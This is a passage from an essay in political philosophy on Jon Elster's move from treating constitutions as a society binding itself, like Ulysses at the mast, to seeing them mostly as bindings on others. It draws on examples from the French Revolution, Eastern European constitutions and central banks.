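# Do constitutions bind their makers or only others? Elster's change of mind and the pledges of AI founders

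## Self-binding and Elster's first account of constitutions

Constitutional precommitment is the theory that a society restrains its own later choices by adopting a constitution, much as a smoker who wants to quit might throw away the last pack. Defenders use it to answer the old complaint that a constitution lets a past generation overrule present voters. They reply that if the people tied their own hands, nobody else is ruling them. The comparison was common in politics long before philosophers examined it closely. Rothwell's dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) quotes the American senator John Potter Stockton, who in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". It also cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described a constitution as Peter sober binding Peter drunk.

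The best-known modern treatment of self-binding is by the Norwegian philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he worked out how people who know their own weakness can act against it in advance, and suggested in passing that some democratic institutions do the same for a whole society. He largely withdrew the suggestion in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). The two books differ over whether a constitution restrains the people who write it or their opponents and successors. The same question applies to private founders, including those of AI companies, who have written charters, trusts and safety pledges to limit what their firms may do later.

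### Ulysses at the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey* the Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors who hear them die. In some versions of the story the sailors leap overboard, and in others they steer onto the rocks. Odysseus, or Ulysses in Latin, wanted to hear the song and survive. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. When he heard the song he begged and threatened them, but they kept rowing and untied him only once the danger had passed.

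*Ulises revisitado*, Elster's essay from the 1990s, describes the general pattern. A person at time 1 wants to do A at time 2, but predicts that when time 2 comes he will want to do B, or will do it anyway, unless something stops him. Precommitment, or self-binding, is acting at time 1 to make B impossible, harder or slower at time 2. In 1979 Elster described Ulysses' predicament as "being weak and knowing it". He called this condition imperfect rationality, since Ulysses was rational enough to think of the rope but not rational enough to listen to the song and stay on board without it.

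Self-binding is odd because people usually prefer more options to fewer. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of Elster's later book, begins from this puzzle, noting that hardly anyone wants less money, fewer possible jobs or a delayed reward. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) observed that a traveller who expects to want to watch the late film normally books a hotel room with a television. Another traveller with the same expectation asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it, to avoid acting on that preference when it comes.

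One reason people might expect to choose badly later is passion, which Elster defines broadly to include drunkenness and drug cravings as well as anger, fear and greed. Passion can upset a plan in several ways. A driver decides before a party to take a taxi home, then gets drunk and believes he is fit to drive. Someone who resolves to stay calm in an unpleasant meeting loses their temper without thinking of the consequences. A smoker who is trying to quit accepts a cigarette while knowing it is a mistake. These differences affect the remedy. Elster argues that a large enough penalty may still sway the driver or the smoker, but that the person who has lost their temper does not respond to incentives at all.

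People also abandon plans with no strong feeling at work, simply because the date has come closer. Economists say that a person discounts the future when a reward next month counts for less than the same reward today. On the hyperbolic account of discounting, which Elster took from behavioural psychology, the present value of a future reward is

value = reward / (1 + kt),

where t is the length of the wait and k is a positive number that measures impatience. Take k = 1, and offer someone a choice between 10 on day 10 and 15 on day 13.

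| Seen from | 10 on day 10 | 15 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/14 = 1.07 |
| Day 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/9 = 1.67 |
| Day 8 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 15/6 = 2.50 |
| Day 10 | 10/1 = 10.00 | 15/4 = 3.75 |

On day 0 the person plans to wait for the larger reward. On day 5 the person values the two rewards equally, and on day 10 takes the smaller reward of 10, though nothing has changed except the time. The example also shows that self-binding has to happen before day 5, while the person would still willingly give up the option of taking the smaller reward. After that, the person would refuse.

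Economists traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction. If that fraction is 0.9, a reward of 15 on day 13 is worth about 1.09 times a reward of 10 on day 10, and this ratio is the same on every day up to day 10. The preference therefore never reverses, and there is nothing to guard against. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster gives a contrasting example of a patient who on March 1 books a dentist appointment for April 1, then cancels on March 30 with a story about a funeral. He cautions that relapses among smokers and gamblers do not prove that people discount hyperbolically, since cravings would explain them just as well. Failing to save for Christmas or to get up early is a better test.

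The remaining reason, strategic time-inconsistency, requires at least two parties. It arises when someone gains by having a promise believed but would gain again by breaking it. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, illustrates it with inflation. Suppose a government announces that prices will not rise. If employers and workers believe it and agree on modest wages, the government then has a motive to let prices rise, because inflation lowers the real cost of labour and firms hire more people. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages to make up for the inflation they expect. The government inflates, and everyone ends up with the same real wage that an honest promise of stable prices would have produced, but with inflation as well. The problem arises even when no one is drunk or impatient, because the government cannot make itself believed unless it gives something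 up.

Ulysses used the most drastic means of binding himself, which was to make the act physically impossible. A clinic for cocaine addicts in Denver, in a case that Elster borrowed from Schelling, used a penalty. A patient could write a letter confessing to drug use, leave it with the clinic and submit to random tests. If a test found cocaine, the clinic posted the letter. In his letter, one doctor asked the Colorado board that licenses doctors to revoke his licence. Christmas clubs, a kind of savings scheme, used delay. Members joined because they could not touch their money until the end of November. They paid in every week, in person, for little or no interest, which made the clubs a terrible investment.

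Elster noticed that delay differs from the other two devices. Ulysses and the doctor each had one particular act to prevent, but a saver may have good reasons for taking money out, and a waiting period only keeps a sudden impulse from deciding the matter. Delay also doesn't make promises believable, since a government that would gain from breaking its word today will still gain after a pause. *Ulysses Revisited* adds one more device, keeping oneself ignorant of the temptation, as the wax did for the crew.

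All these devices raise a problem of loyalty for whoever operates them. The crew had two sets of orders from the same captain and obeyed the earlier set. That seems right because we assume that the self who binds is clear-headed and that the later self will not be, an assumption we may call cognitive asymmetry. Schelling thought that bystanders usually side with the earlier self, and that in familiar cases, such as a drunk friend asking for the car keys, they are right to. But he distrusted his own confidence about this, remarking that he wrote only when he was awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented".

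### How a constitution makes itself hard to change

Elster's political equivalent of the rope is constitutional law. He distinguishes it from ordinary law because it regulates the most basic features of political life, is harder for a legislature to change than a statute, and prevails when the two conflict. Self-binding depends mainly on the difficulty of change, which lawyers call entrenchment. Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, an earlier thesis, gives the usual argument for entrenchment, which is that people can learn the law and plan around it if its foundations are stable, and that a minority has recourse when a majority treats it badly.

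Elster's 1990s survey of amendment rules found many ways to entrench constitutional provisions. Germany's constitution puts basic rights beyond amendment. Many countries require a two-thirds majority in parliament, federal states commonly ask their member states to ratify, and some countries hold a referendum. Drafters also combine requirements. Norway requires both a supermajority and a delay, since one parliament must propose an amendment and another adopt it after an election. France accepts either a three-fifths majority in parliament or a simple majority followed by a referendum. In Bulgaria, an amendment passes if three-quarters of all members support it in three votes on three different days. If it wins between two-thirds and three-quarters, it may return after two to five months, and two-thirds is then enough.

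A supermajority requirement works only if it is itself hard to repeal. Poland's constitution in the early 1990s let parliament override the constitutional court, and a statute required a two-thirds vote to do so. Since a simple majority could repeal the statute, Elster called the requirement essentially fictitious. Canada, at the opposite extreme, required unanimity for any change to its amendment procedure.

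The text is not always enough either. For a long time India's parliament responded to unwelcome supreme court rulings by amending the constitution. Austria's parliament did the same, and once wrote a law on Vienna's taxis into the constitution after the Austrian court had struck it down. Both parliaments followed the rules for amendment, but Elster thought that such conduct violates constitutionalism, by which he meant a general tendency to abide by the constitution and by judicial review. He argued that where this tendency exists, constitutions change slowly compared with ordinary politics.

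Elster pointed out that these hurdles only partly match the devices one person can use to bind himself. Impossibility and delay have clear counterparts in a ban on amendment and a compulsory wait, but cost has almost no constitutional counterpart. The closest example he found was a Norwegian law that let the government give orders to the central bank but required the government to inform parliament, which made interference embarrassing. Supermajorities have no counterpart in one person's life because they depend on a relation between people, since a two-thirds rule lets a little over a third of the members block all the others.

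### The conditions of 1979

*Ulysses and the Sirens* was mainly about individuals, and the tests it laid down for self-binding were tests of individual conduct. Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* collects the five of them:

1. A person binds himself by carrying out a decision at time 1 in order to make it more likely that he will carry out another decision at time 2. The purpose is essential. A smoker who refuses to buy another pack meets the condition, and one who leaves the cigarettes at home by accident does not.
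2. If the earlier act changes the options available at time 2, the new set of options must not include the whole of the old one. Saving now in order to have more to spend later therefore does not count, because it takes nothing away.
3. The act must set up a causal process in the outside world. This rules out mere resolutions, or "decisions to decide". Someone who has broken several already has good evidence about the next.
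4. The person must meet less resistance in binding himself than he would have met in making the later choice unaided. A smoker too weak to quit gains nothing from a course of training that takes as much willpower as quitting.
5. Binding must be an act of commission, not of omission.

Rothwell takes the second condition to require something close to irreversibility. On this reading, keeping pills in the next room does not bind a person who abuses them, though a locked dispenser comes much nearer to doing so. Elster's wording looks more permissive. In the same book, he counted telling friends that one is about to stop smoking as a way of changing the available options. After the announcement, the person can still smoke, but not without hearing sarcastic comments. If losing the comfortable version of an act is enough, a constitution that only makes change troublesome might also qualify.

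Elster explained the fifth condition only briefly and admitted that omission and commission are hard to tell apart. He included it because wanting to stay in a state is no evidence that a person would have entered it freely. He was thinking of upbringing, since nearly any education, good or bad, can produce an adult who approves of it. The point also applies quite directly to constitutions. A familiar defence of old constitutions, which Rothwell also reports in *The Constitution of Theseus*, is that citizens tacitly agree to a text when they could amend it but don't. By Elster's standard, these citizens have not bound themselves, because they were born under the constitution and have simply stayed under it.

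### Elections and central banks

The political examples take up little of the 1979 book. They begin with direct democracy, where citizens vote on every issue or can recall their representatives whenever they like. Elster thought such a system would keep reversing its own plans, and he called it "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient". Periodic elections seem to remedy this. Voters give up the power to dismiss their representatives between elections, which gives policies that hurt at first some time to work. In a passage no longer than a paragraph, Elster cautiously suggested that one could interpret periodic elections as "the electorate's method of binding itself" against its own impulsiveness.

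He then added an idea from the economist Assar Lindbeck. Fixed election dates tempt politicians to do unpopular things early in the term and hand out favours at the end. If elections came at random intervals, politicians could not time the favours. Elster suggested that the electorate would bind both itself and the politicians with such a scheme. He also discussed Athenian practices that the historian Moses Finley had treated as safeguards of stability, including ostracism, a vote to send a leading citizen into exile, and the *graphe paranomon*, a prosecution of someone who had proposed an unlawful decree.

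Elections with fixed terms take an option away, and they do so through institutions in the outside world, as Elster's conditions require. But they have trouble meeting his first condition, which calls for a decision and a motive. It is hard to name an occasion on which any electorate chose to vote only every few years in order to guard against its own later choices. Elster later gave up the example for this reason.

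The independent central bank, his other example, is a stronger case because its purpose is easier to document. It addresses the inflation problem described above. A government that cannot credibly promise stable prices hands monetary policy to people who have less to gain from breaking the promise. It could instead write a rule for the money supply into the constitution, but Elster thought this a poor choice, since a simple rule could not handle surprises and a rule that covered every surprise would be impossibly complex. The usual solution is therefore to leave the decisions to officials' judgement and make it hard for the government to influence those officials. When Norway founded its central bank in 1816, it put the bank in Trondheim, several hundred miles from the capital. The Czech constitution forbids the government to give the bank instructions. *Central Banks*, a chapter for *The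 Cambridge Handbook of Constitutional Theory*, reports that these banks are now typically run by unelected officials who serve long fixed terms and can be removed only for serious misconduct. It counts at least 78 national constitutions that mention the central bank's status.

Economists still use the image. An opinion column from the Richmond Fed (2026), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, opens with Odysseus at the mast and attributes the Fed's independence to "the siren song of easy money".

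By Elster's later account, *Ulysses and the Sirens* already called the metaphor only partially valid for constitution-making and the idea of a society binding "itself" controversial. Two of the difficulties appear within a few pages of the passage on elections. The first is that the constituent assembly, the body that writes a constitution, decides for everyone who comes later but owes that privilege to historical accident. The second is what Elster called the paradox of democracy: each generation wants to be free to bind its successors but does not want to be bound by its predecessors. He concluded that later generations have no obligation to feel bound and no legitimate right to bind those who follow them. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim about elections. If no generation may bind the next, a constitution counts as self-binding at most for the people who adopted it, and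 only while they are alive to be tempted.

### Spinoza's king

Three centuries before Elster, Spinoza used Ulysses in the *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677, to show that a king can be absolute and still be subject to law. (Elster's essay of the 1990s places the passage in the earlier *Theological-Political Treatise*.) Spinoza begins with the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal their own established laws. He argues that the fundamental laws of a state count as the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order that contradicts those laws are obeying him completely. Ulysses's crew likewise obeyed him when they left him tied up despite his threats, and he thanked them afterwards. Kings are men and can be tempted as Ulysses was, so, Spinoza writes, they usually instruct their judges to administer justice and defer to no one, "not even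 the king himself", if he commands something against established law.

This is a less clear case of political self-binding than it looks, even though the same man gives the instruction on a good day and runs into it on a bad one. Spinoza mentions in the same passage that nobody ever becomes king without explicit terms. If other people set those terms, they did at least some of the binding, and the result is not entirely the king's own permanent decree. The king may well accept the terms, and may even be glad of them later, but that would not be enough to meet Elster's fifth condition.

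The modern examples involve far more people. Voters today elect their representatives on a timetable that an assembly set, perhaps before they were born. A parliament that makes the central bank independent constrains future finance ministers, many of them from parties that voted against the law. Elster wrote in 1994 that when a whole society binds itself, the self doing the binding can be "both less and more" than the self it restrains. Ulysses ordered his own restraint, but with a constitution it is an open question whether the people who make it are the same as the people it binds.

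## Elster's retreat: constitutions mostly bind other people

Elster took back much of his 1979 suggestion in the mid-1990s. In *Ulises revisitado*, which he described as partly an essay in self-criticism, he wrote that he had taken the idea of a society binding itself more seriously than it deserved. He credited the change largely to Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian who was his friend and mentor. Seip had objected to the 1979 book that in politics "people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) called the remark "too stark", but judged it closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-makers mainly restrain themselves. He added that Ulysses bound both himself and others, since he tied himself to the mast and put wax in the rowers' ears.

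Elster's doubts had grown gradually. In *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) he had already discussed how misleading it can be to treat a group as one large individual. Yet his 1994 article on courts and central banks still opened with the line about constitutions as chains. *Ulises revisitado* cites work from 1995, and the 2000 book gave the subject a chapter of nearly ninety pages. There he admitted that in 1979 he had come close to claiming that people adopt constitutions to bind themselves, and that societies ought to bind themselves in this way. He now thought both claims were open to dispute.

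His case against the older view rests on four premises:

1. A society is not a single actor that can bind "itself".
2. No group within a society has an inherent claim to speak for everyone's long-term interest.
3. People who make constitutions have partisan motives, which set them against rivals and successors.
4. The useful effect of a rule does not show why anyone adopted it.

### The king's troops and the property clause

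Elster's simplest example comes from the French Revolution. In July 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment from Flanders to march on Paris. These moves set off the upheavals of 14 July and of 5 and 6 October, and the assembly won. Its constitution of September 1791 barred the king from moving or keeping any regiment within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested or allowed it.

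Spinoza's king instructed his own judges, but Louis played no part in making this rule. The constitution let him veto legislation but not the constitution itself. The assembly gave nothing up, since the legislature could let the troops in whenever it liked, so the rule bound only the assembly's rival, the king.

Elster argued that a majority binds only the minority, even when it protects something it values itself. Suppose constitution-makers vote by simple majority to put property rights beyond the reach of ordinary legislation, and require two-thirds of a later legislature to lift the protection. This case looks more like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because the same people seem to have chosen both the goal and the constraint. Emmanuel Sieyès, a leading political thinker of the French Revolution, would have said that the whole nation had chosen them, because he held that a majority's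 opinion becomes the general will once the majority has spoken. The French assembly took this idea so seriously that it kept no count of the votes for and against a proposal. Elster thought the idea impossible to accept.

The majority may also want to protect a policy that they fear will soon lose majority support in the country. Suppose 51 percent of the makers favour strong property rights. If they pass an ordinary statute, their opponents can repeal it as soon as they have a majority. If they write the protection into the constitution and require 67 percent to remove it, the clause will survive even if support falls to 34 percent, assuming that the legislature mirrors the population.

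Unlike Ulysses, who feared that he would change his own mind, these makers expect to keep their opinion and fear that other people will change theirs, leaving them outnumbered. The rule does limit its makers to some degree, since any of them who later came to favour redistribution would face the same 67 percent threshold. But Elster's 1979 conditions required that a person act in order to steer his own later choice, and here that limit is a side effect. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro later objected that binding others can require binding oneself as well.

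If only property owners can vote, a majority in the assembly may represent a minority of the population from the start, without having lost anyone's support. Makers who expect the vote to widen can use the constitution to protect themselves against the new voters. Elster quotes the scholar Thornton Anderson, who argued that the American framers did this in 1787 to defend property against an expected majority of people without it. In Anderson's view, they thereby tied their descendants to a rigid system.

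Scholars dispute how far this motivated the framers. The historian Charles Beard argued that they acted mainly for their own economic benefit. Elster (1995), in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, wrote that few scholars still defend that thesis, although statistical studies of the framers' votes suggest that their economic interests partly explain how they voted. Even if Beard was wrong, the example still describes a possible case, because it requires only makers who foresee a wider electorate and a rule that the new voters will find hard to change.

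### Society as one large individual

Elster accepted that a person is not a single actor either, and thought that people often bind themselves because they are divided. A smoker who throws away a pack, for example, is protecting one part of himself from another. But Elster held that in an individual one part is in charge, and can plan for the long term and restrain the short-sighted impulses of the rest. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," he wrote in 2000. It consists of many people, none of whom is to the others what a person's judgement is to his cravings.

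The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a stronger idea of membership. On his view, a genuine member of a political community shares in what the community does, even after arguing and voting against it, just as a player shares in the team's defeat without having caused it. This may be a good account of responsibility, since a citizen can feel ashamed of a war he opposed or owe taxes to repay a debt he voted against. But it explains self-binding much less well, because self-binding depends on what people were trying to do. The delegate who voted against the property clause was not trying to restrain himself, and it would be odd to say that he bound himself because the other side won.

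Elster (2006) later considered, in *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, whether a legislature that writes a constitution binds itself or binds others to enlarge its own freedom of action. He thought each description was partly right but too simple. A legislature that sets the ground rules for later legislatures can bind itself in a loose sense, because it will still exist when the rules apply. A convention that meets only to write a constitution and then disbands, as the Philadelphia convention of 1787 did, "has no enduring 'self' to bind". The assemblies that wrote constitutions in Eastern Europe after 1989 were also ordinary legislatures, so they at least had something at stake in their own rules.

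A parliament binds itself only in a loose sense, because its members change. After three or four elections, it may have the same name and procedures but hardly any members who voted for the constitution. Its early members can bind themselves for a term or two, but after that they are binding their successors.

### Who speaks for the long run

Even if a society has no governing part by nature, some group might deserve to play that role. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc says he often discusses with his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. On the ship, both sets of orders came from one captain, who had explained the plan beforehand. In politics, the people who want the earlier orders lifted are often not the people who gave them, and each group can claim to be the sober one.

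Educated elites used to claim this position openly. According to Elster, delegates in both Philadelphia and Paris spoke constantly of the need to restrain the passions of majorities, and they justified a second chamber partly by arguing that it would slow legislation until tempers cooled. They also expected the upper chamber itself to be calmer, and to make it so they proposed a smaller membership, longer terms, indirect election, a higher minimum age and stricter property qualifications. The property qualifications are hard to take at face value, because owning land does not make people calmer but does give them a reason to vote against cancelling debts.

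The American framers commonly saw themselves as a minority protecting the majority from its own lasting passions and interests. A competing interpretation is that the minority was protecting itself from the majority. Elster thought neither counted as self-binding, because in both cases politicians were trying to get their way by binding others, whether or not those others benefited.

Elster's smaller and more recent example comes from Norway, his home country. Some people in the government had opposed exploring for oil north of the 62nd parallel because they expected that a discovery would put politicians under irresistible pressure to start drilling. They lost the argument, and Elster says they turned out to be right. Later, one of the parties proposed a constitutional amendment to reserve oil income above a certain level for future pensions. The party presented the amendment as a way to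 protect future generations, but Elster thought a more important motive was to win older people's votes. The proposal also failed.

Elster concluded from cases like these that claims to represent everyone's long-term interest are usually opportunistic and hypocritical. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and he denies only that any group has an *inherent* claim. A group might still earn one, for example by winning an election to draft the constitution and then submitting its text to a referendum. That would give the group authority to decide, but not better judgement than later voters.

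Elster's 1995 survey found that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis, such as a revolution, a lost war or the collapse of a regime. Sweden's constitution of 1974, written in quiet times, was a rare exception. This pattern is awkward for the idea that a constitution is Peter sober binding Peter drunk, because its makers are so often writing in the middle of an upheaval.

### What the makers want

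In the same survey, Elster sorted the motives of people who write constitutions into interest, passion and reason. By reason he meant an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. He found personal interest fairly marginal, though it mattered in some cases. Members of the Czech parliament, for instance, gave themselves such strong immunity from prosecution that, in Elster's words, they "used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties".

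Group interest mattered much more. Large parties usually want majority voting in single-member districts, which favours them, and small parties want proportional representation. A party with a strong presidential candidate tends to argue that the country needs a strong president. In Czechoslovakia, Slovakia had a third of the population and secured half the seats on the constitutional court. In public, all these groups appealed to impartial values such as stability, democracy or equality.

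Elster also suspected that assemblies favour the institution they belong to, and thought this might be the most important factor in Eastern Europe. He drew four predictions from the idea and checked them against the new constitutions there.

| Prediction | Result in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|
| Parliaments that write constitutions will keep the executive and the courts weak | Largely true of the executive, but constitutional courts were strong except in Poland and Romania |
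| Assemblies will copy their own number of chambers | True except in the Czech Republic |
| Presidents who take part will push for a strong presidency | Wałęsa and Havel did, though Elster believed they also thought the country needed one |
| Parliaments will give themselves wide powers to amend the constitution | True except in Romania, which requires a referendum |

The result on amendments supports Seip most directly. A parliament that wanted to guard against its own later impulses could have required every amendment to wait for an election or pass a referendum. Most of these parliaments did neither, so they could still amend the constitution themselves. Assemblies that will go on to govern also have more opportunity to bargain over the text. Elster (2015) noted that members who expect to work together afterwards may be able to trade votes, since each can later reward or punish the other.

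The American framers were less crude, but they too were writing rules for the people who would come after them. Elster observed that they designed institutions on the philosopher David Hume's principle that "every man must be supposed a knave", while believing that they themselves had higher motives.

Elster nevertheless warned against treating all talk of the public interest as disguised self-interest, and offered James Madison as a framer whose conduct self-interest cannot explain. He also thought the cynical view incoherent, because if nobody cared about the public good, nobody would gain by appealing to it. So the premise that framers act from partisan motives is a generalisation with exceptions, and each rule needs its own evidence of motive.

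In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster considered weakening these motives by delaying when constitutional provisions take effect. If the delay were ten years, say, the makers would find it harder to tell which party would benefit. He called the idea utopian, because countries that need a new constitution in a crisis can seldom wait that long.

### Useful effects and original purposes

Elster had the most trouble with his 1979 suggestion that periodic elections protect voters from their own impulsiveness. He later described *Ulysses and the Sirens* as, in part, a crusade against functional explanations, which account for an institution by pointing to some good it does, without showing that the good had anything to do with its existence. He admitted that he had made exactly this mistake. Obviously, he wrote, no electorate had ever bound itself in this way. If voters can no longer recall their representatives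 at will, the reason surely has less to do with the motives of voters than with those of politicians, who might prefer four secure years to a job they could lose any week.

Elster cited an earlier instance of the same reasoning. In the French assembly of 1789, the count of Lally-Tollendal praised the two houses of the British parliament for handing executive powers back to the crown, and said they had done it to defend the people against themselves.

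The history of the Czech Senate shows how much the effect of a constitutional provision can differ from its purpose. In 1992 the Czech parliament wrote an upper house into its constitution. Observers widely saw this as an inducement to the Czech members of the federal parliament, who were to get seats in the Senate if they voted to dissolve Czechoslovakia. To keep these rivals out of the limelight, the deputies then broke the promise, and three years later nobody had scheduled a Senate election. Two commentators cited by Elster argued that the result was good, because it left the country with a single chamber that nobody could dissolve, and so with a stable government. Someone who knew only the result might conclude that the Czechs had wisely bound themselves to stability.

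To avoid such mistakes, Elster separated three ways of reading a constitutional rule. The explanatory reading concerns whether people adopted the rule to limit their own freedom of action and their successors'. The functional reading concerns whether the rule restrains some political actors to good effect, regardless of who adopted it or why. The normative reading concerns whether a country ought to have the rule.

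The three can differ for the same rule. One example is the requirement that two successive parliaments approve an amendment. Elster thought that makers introduced such delays to contain passion. The delay could also protect a country from hyperbolic discounting, which can lead it to reverse its plans merely because a date has come closer. But he knew of no one who had given that as a reason for a constitutional rule, even after the economist Robert Strotz described the problem in 1955. So hyperbolic discounting may be part of a functional account of the delay, or an argument for adopting one today, but it cannot explain why the rule exists.

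On the normative reading, supporters of a new constitutional rule have to show that the matter needs regulating and that the constitution should regulate it rather than a statute. Elster listed proposals for such rules, including balanced budgets, term limits and independence for state-owned media. On balanced budgets, he thought it at least conceivable that Congress has the weakness of St Augustine, who prayed for chastity, but not yet. Each year it might sincerely intend to balance the budget later. An amendment could help, but to get it passed, its supporters might have to delay its start until the next Congress or a later one.

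These distinctions weaken the defence that the people bound themselves, because that defence depends on who adopted a rule and why. If a rule merely has good effects, its defenders can say that it makes voters better off, but not that voters chose it. That may not satisfy someone who objects to being bound by the decisions of people now dead.

### Where makers did bind themselves

Elster still thought that explicit self-binding happens. His clearest case was Hungary, where the constituent assembly of 1989–90 created a powerful constitutional court that could strike down parliament's laws. The case is strong because the assembly was itself a legislature, yet it gave real power to judges, the opposite of what his theory of institutional interest predicts. In 1991, by contrast, Romania's assembly let parliament overrule the constitutional court with a two-thirds majority.

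*Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts* offers another possible explanation, that politicians who expect to lose power create such courts as insurance. A party that fears defeat wants judges who can restrain the winners, and will put up with the same judges while it governs. The paper compares the design of courts in Eastern Europe with the strength of the largest party in each legislature, and finds powerful, independent courts where politics was divided or deadlocked. A regional pattern can't establish what one assembly intended. But if the Hungarians did want insurance, they accepted a limit on themselves in order to limit others, which puts the case somewhere between Ulysses and Seip.

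His other example was the Czech central bank. When a parliament restrains the executive it is usually binding someone else, but in a parliamentary system the executive comes from the parliament's own majority. Elster therefore thought that the Czech parliament may have been binding itself in 1992, when it forbade the government to give the bank instructions. Here too the motive is less certain than the effect. The political scientist Juliet Johnson describes an international consensus in the late 1980s that central banks should be insulated from political influence, and reports that post-communist governments quickly embraced it. The Czechs may have feared their own future temptations, or they may have copied respectable countries. Both motives are possible at once, since a government can copy a rule for the same reason that other governments adopted it.

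Stephen Holmes, an American political theorist, agrees that the comparison with Ulysses fails but thinks that powerful people have good reasons to bind themselves even when no popular majority is pressing them. Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, gives the example of public borrowing. A government that credibly commits to repaying its loans can borrow at lower interest than one that remains free to default. It resists the Sirens, he writes, partly "in a bid to become a Siren" and attract the lenders' money. Holmes concedes that creditors and their allies put the Contracts Clause into the American constitution to resist debtors, but he argues that protecting creditors can also serve a government that borrows.

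This is strategic time-inconsistency again, and it is a problem for Seip's "never". The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi had argued that the forces that push a state into bad policies will also push it into bad commitments. Elster thought this could not be right in general. A government that cares only about the public good may still be unable to make its promises believable, which gives it an honest reason to give up some of its freedom.

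Successors may welcome a restraint of this kind. A finance minister who takes office twenty years later faces much the same lenders and unions, and gains from the credibility that an earlier government established. Elster's explanatory reading allows for this, because it includes rules meant for people who will later be in the makers' position. But her predecessors, not she, adopted the rule that binds her.

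Later generations can also keep an old rule for a new reason. Elster thought this partly redeemed his error about elections, since a useful effect may explain why an institution lasts even if it cannot explain how it began. He cited the changing justifications for second chambers. A parliament comes close to binding itself if it deliberately keeps an upper house to slow hasty legislation, whatever the founders intended. Never having considered abolishing the upper house does not count, at least by the 1979 standard, which excluded omissions.

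These exceptions exist but are fairly narrow. In *Die genetische Entschlüsselung der politischen Ordnung*, Offe and Pies (2007) examined Elster's work on post-communist constitutions and concluded that the supposed benefits of collective self-binding apply only to a very limited extent when a new order is founded.

### Passion last, stability first

At the end of *Ulises revisitado*, Elster ranked the reasons for self-binding in constitution-making and reversed the order that holds for individuals. He thought that restraining passion and impulse, the most important reason for a person to bind himself, was the least important in constitution-making. Stability came first, followed by time-inconsistency, which could also matter a good deal.

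Although the framers spoke often about passion, they mostly meant other people's, which is consistent with this ranking. Makers are also less likely to guard against passions they share. In Bulgaria, Elster's example, feeling against the Turkish minority was strong and the country could have used firm constitutional protection for minorities, but the majority in the constituent assembly shared the public's feelings. The 1991 constitution protected minorities less than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe, and even that protection came largely from pressure by the Council of Europe. Elster concluded that makers may guard against a sudden passion but should not be expected to guard against a permanent one. Outsiders sometimes do it for them, as American occupation forces did when they wrote Japan's constitution in 1946, but then the country has not bound itself.

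A constitution can provide stability without anyone having unusual self-knowledge. Elster argued that, within limits, it matters more for a country to have some constitution that shifting majorities cannot overturn than to have any particular one. He thought a settled constitution helps people plan and invest, and lets parties work better because they can take the electoral system for granted. He also cited the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that if a bare majority could confiscate a minority's wealth, both sides would spend enormous sums promoting and resisting such laws.

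Another benefit comes from the theory of voting. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three constitutions, X, Y and Z, as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y | Z |
| B | Y | Z | X |
| C | Z | X | Y |

Groups A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. Whichever constitution is in force, a majority wants to replace it with another, so the country could cycle through the three forever without anyone changing their mind. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that, under fairly weak restrictions on voters' preferences, such cycles cannot occur if a change requires 64 percent of the vote. In the table every winning side has two-thirds of the voters, which is more than 64 percent, so the restrictions must exclude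 an electorate split as evenly as this one.

If the threshold is high, every proposal might fail. That would be serious for a budget, which has to be passed every year, but if no new constitution can get 64 percent, the old one stays in force. Elster thought arguments like this justified supermajorities better than the protection of minorities did. He thought ethnic and religious minorities deserved rights that no majority, however large, could remove.

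He argued that supermajorities prevent voting cycles, not that anyone had adopted them for that purpose. He also acknowledged that what suits the existing parties may not suit society. Major change in American politics, for instance, might bring in new forces and raise participation. But he expected constant change to produce fatigue and anarchy. The argument from stability also applies whoever wrote the rules and whatever they wanted. Investors could plan around the property clause that 51 percent forced on everyone else just as well as around one the whole country had agreed to.

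## Whether a rule its makers can change binds them at all

Investors who plan around a property clause rely on it being hard to repeal and on people in power respecting it until someone repeals it. Elster had doubts about both, apart from his doubts about the makers' motives. Even makers who sincerely want to restrain themselves may have no means of doing so.

### Difficult but not impossible

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster used "binding" strictly to mean making an act impossible, as Ulysses did, and loosely to mean constraining, or making the act harder. Constitutions usually only constrain, and Elster thought that even a clause nobody may amend does not strictly bind, because people can always act outside the constitution.

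An individual can hand control to someone else, as when an heir who is afraid of squandering an inheritance buys a certificate that the bank won't cash for a year. But Elster argued that a society has no such outside party, except where an international body such as the International Monetary Fund can enforce its terms. Thomas Hobbes had gone further in 1651, reasoning that a sovereign who can repeal any law can free himself whenever he likes, and that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound" (quoted in *Parchment and Politics*, by the constitutional scholar Daryl Levinson, 2011).

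One objection is that the makers can lawfully change the rule. The other is that they can ignore it, and nobody outside will enforce it.

### The Sejm changes its own rules

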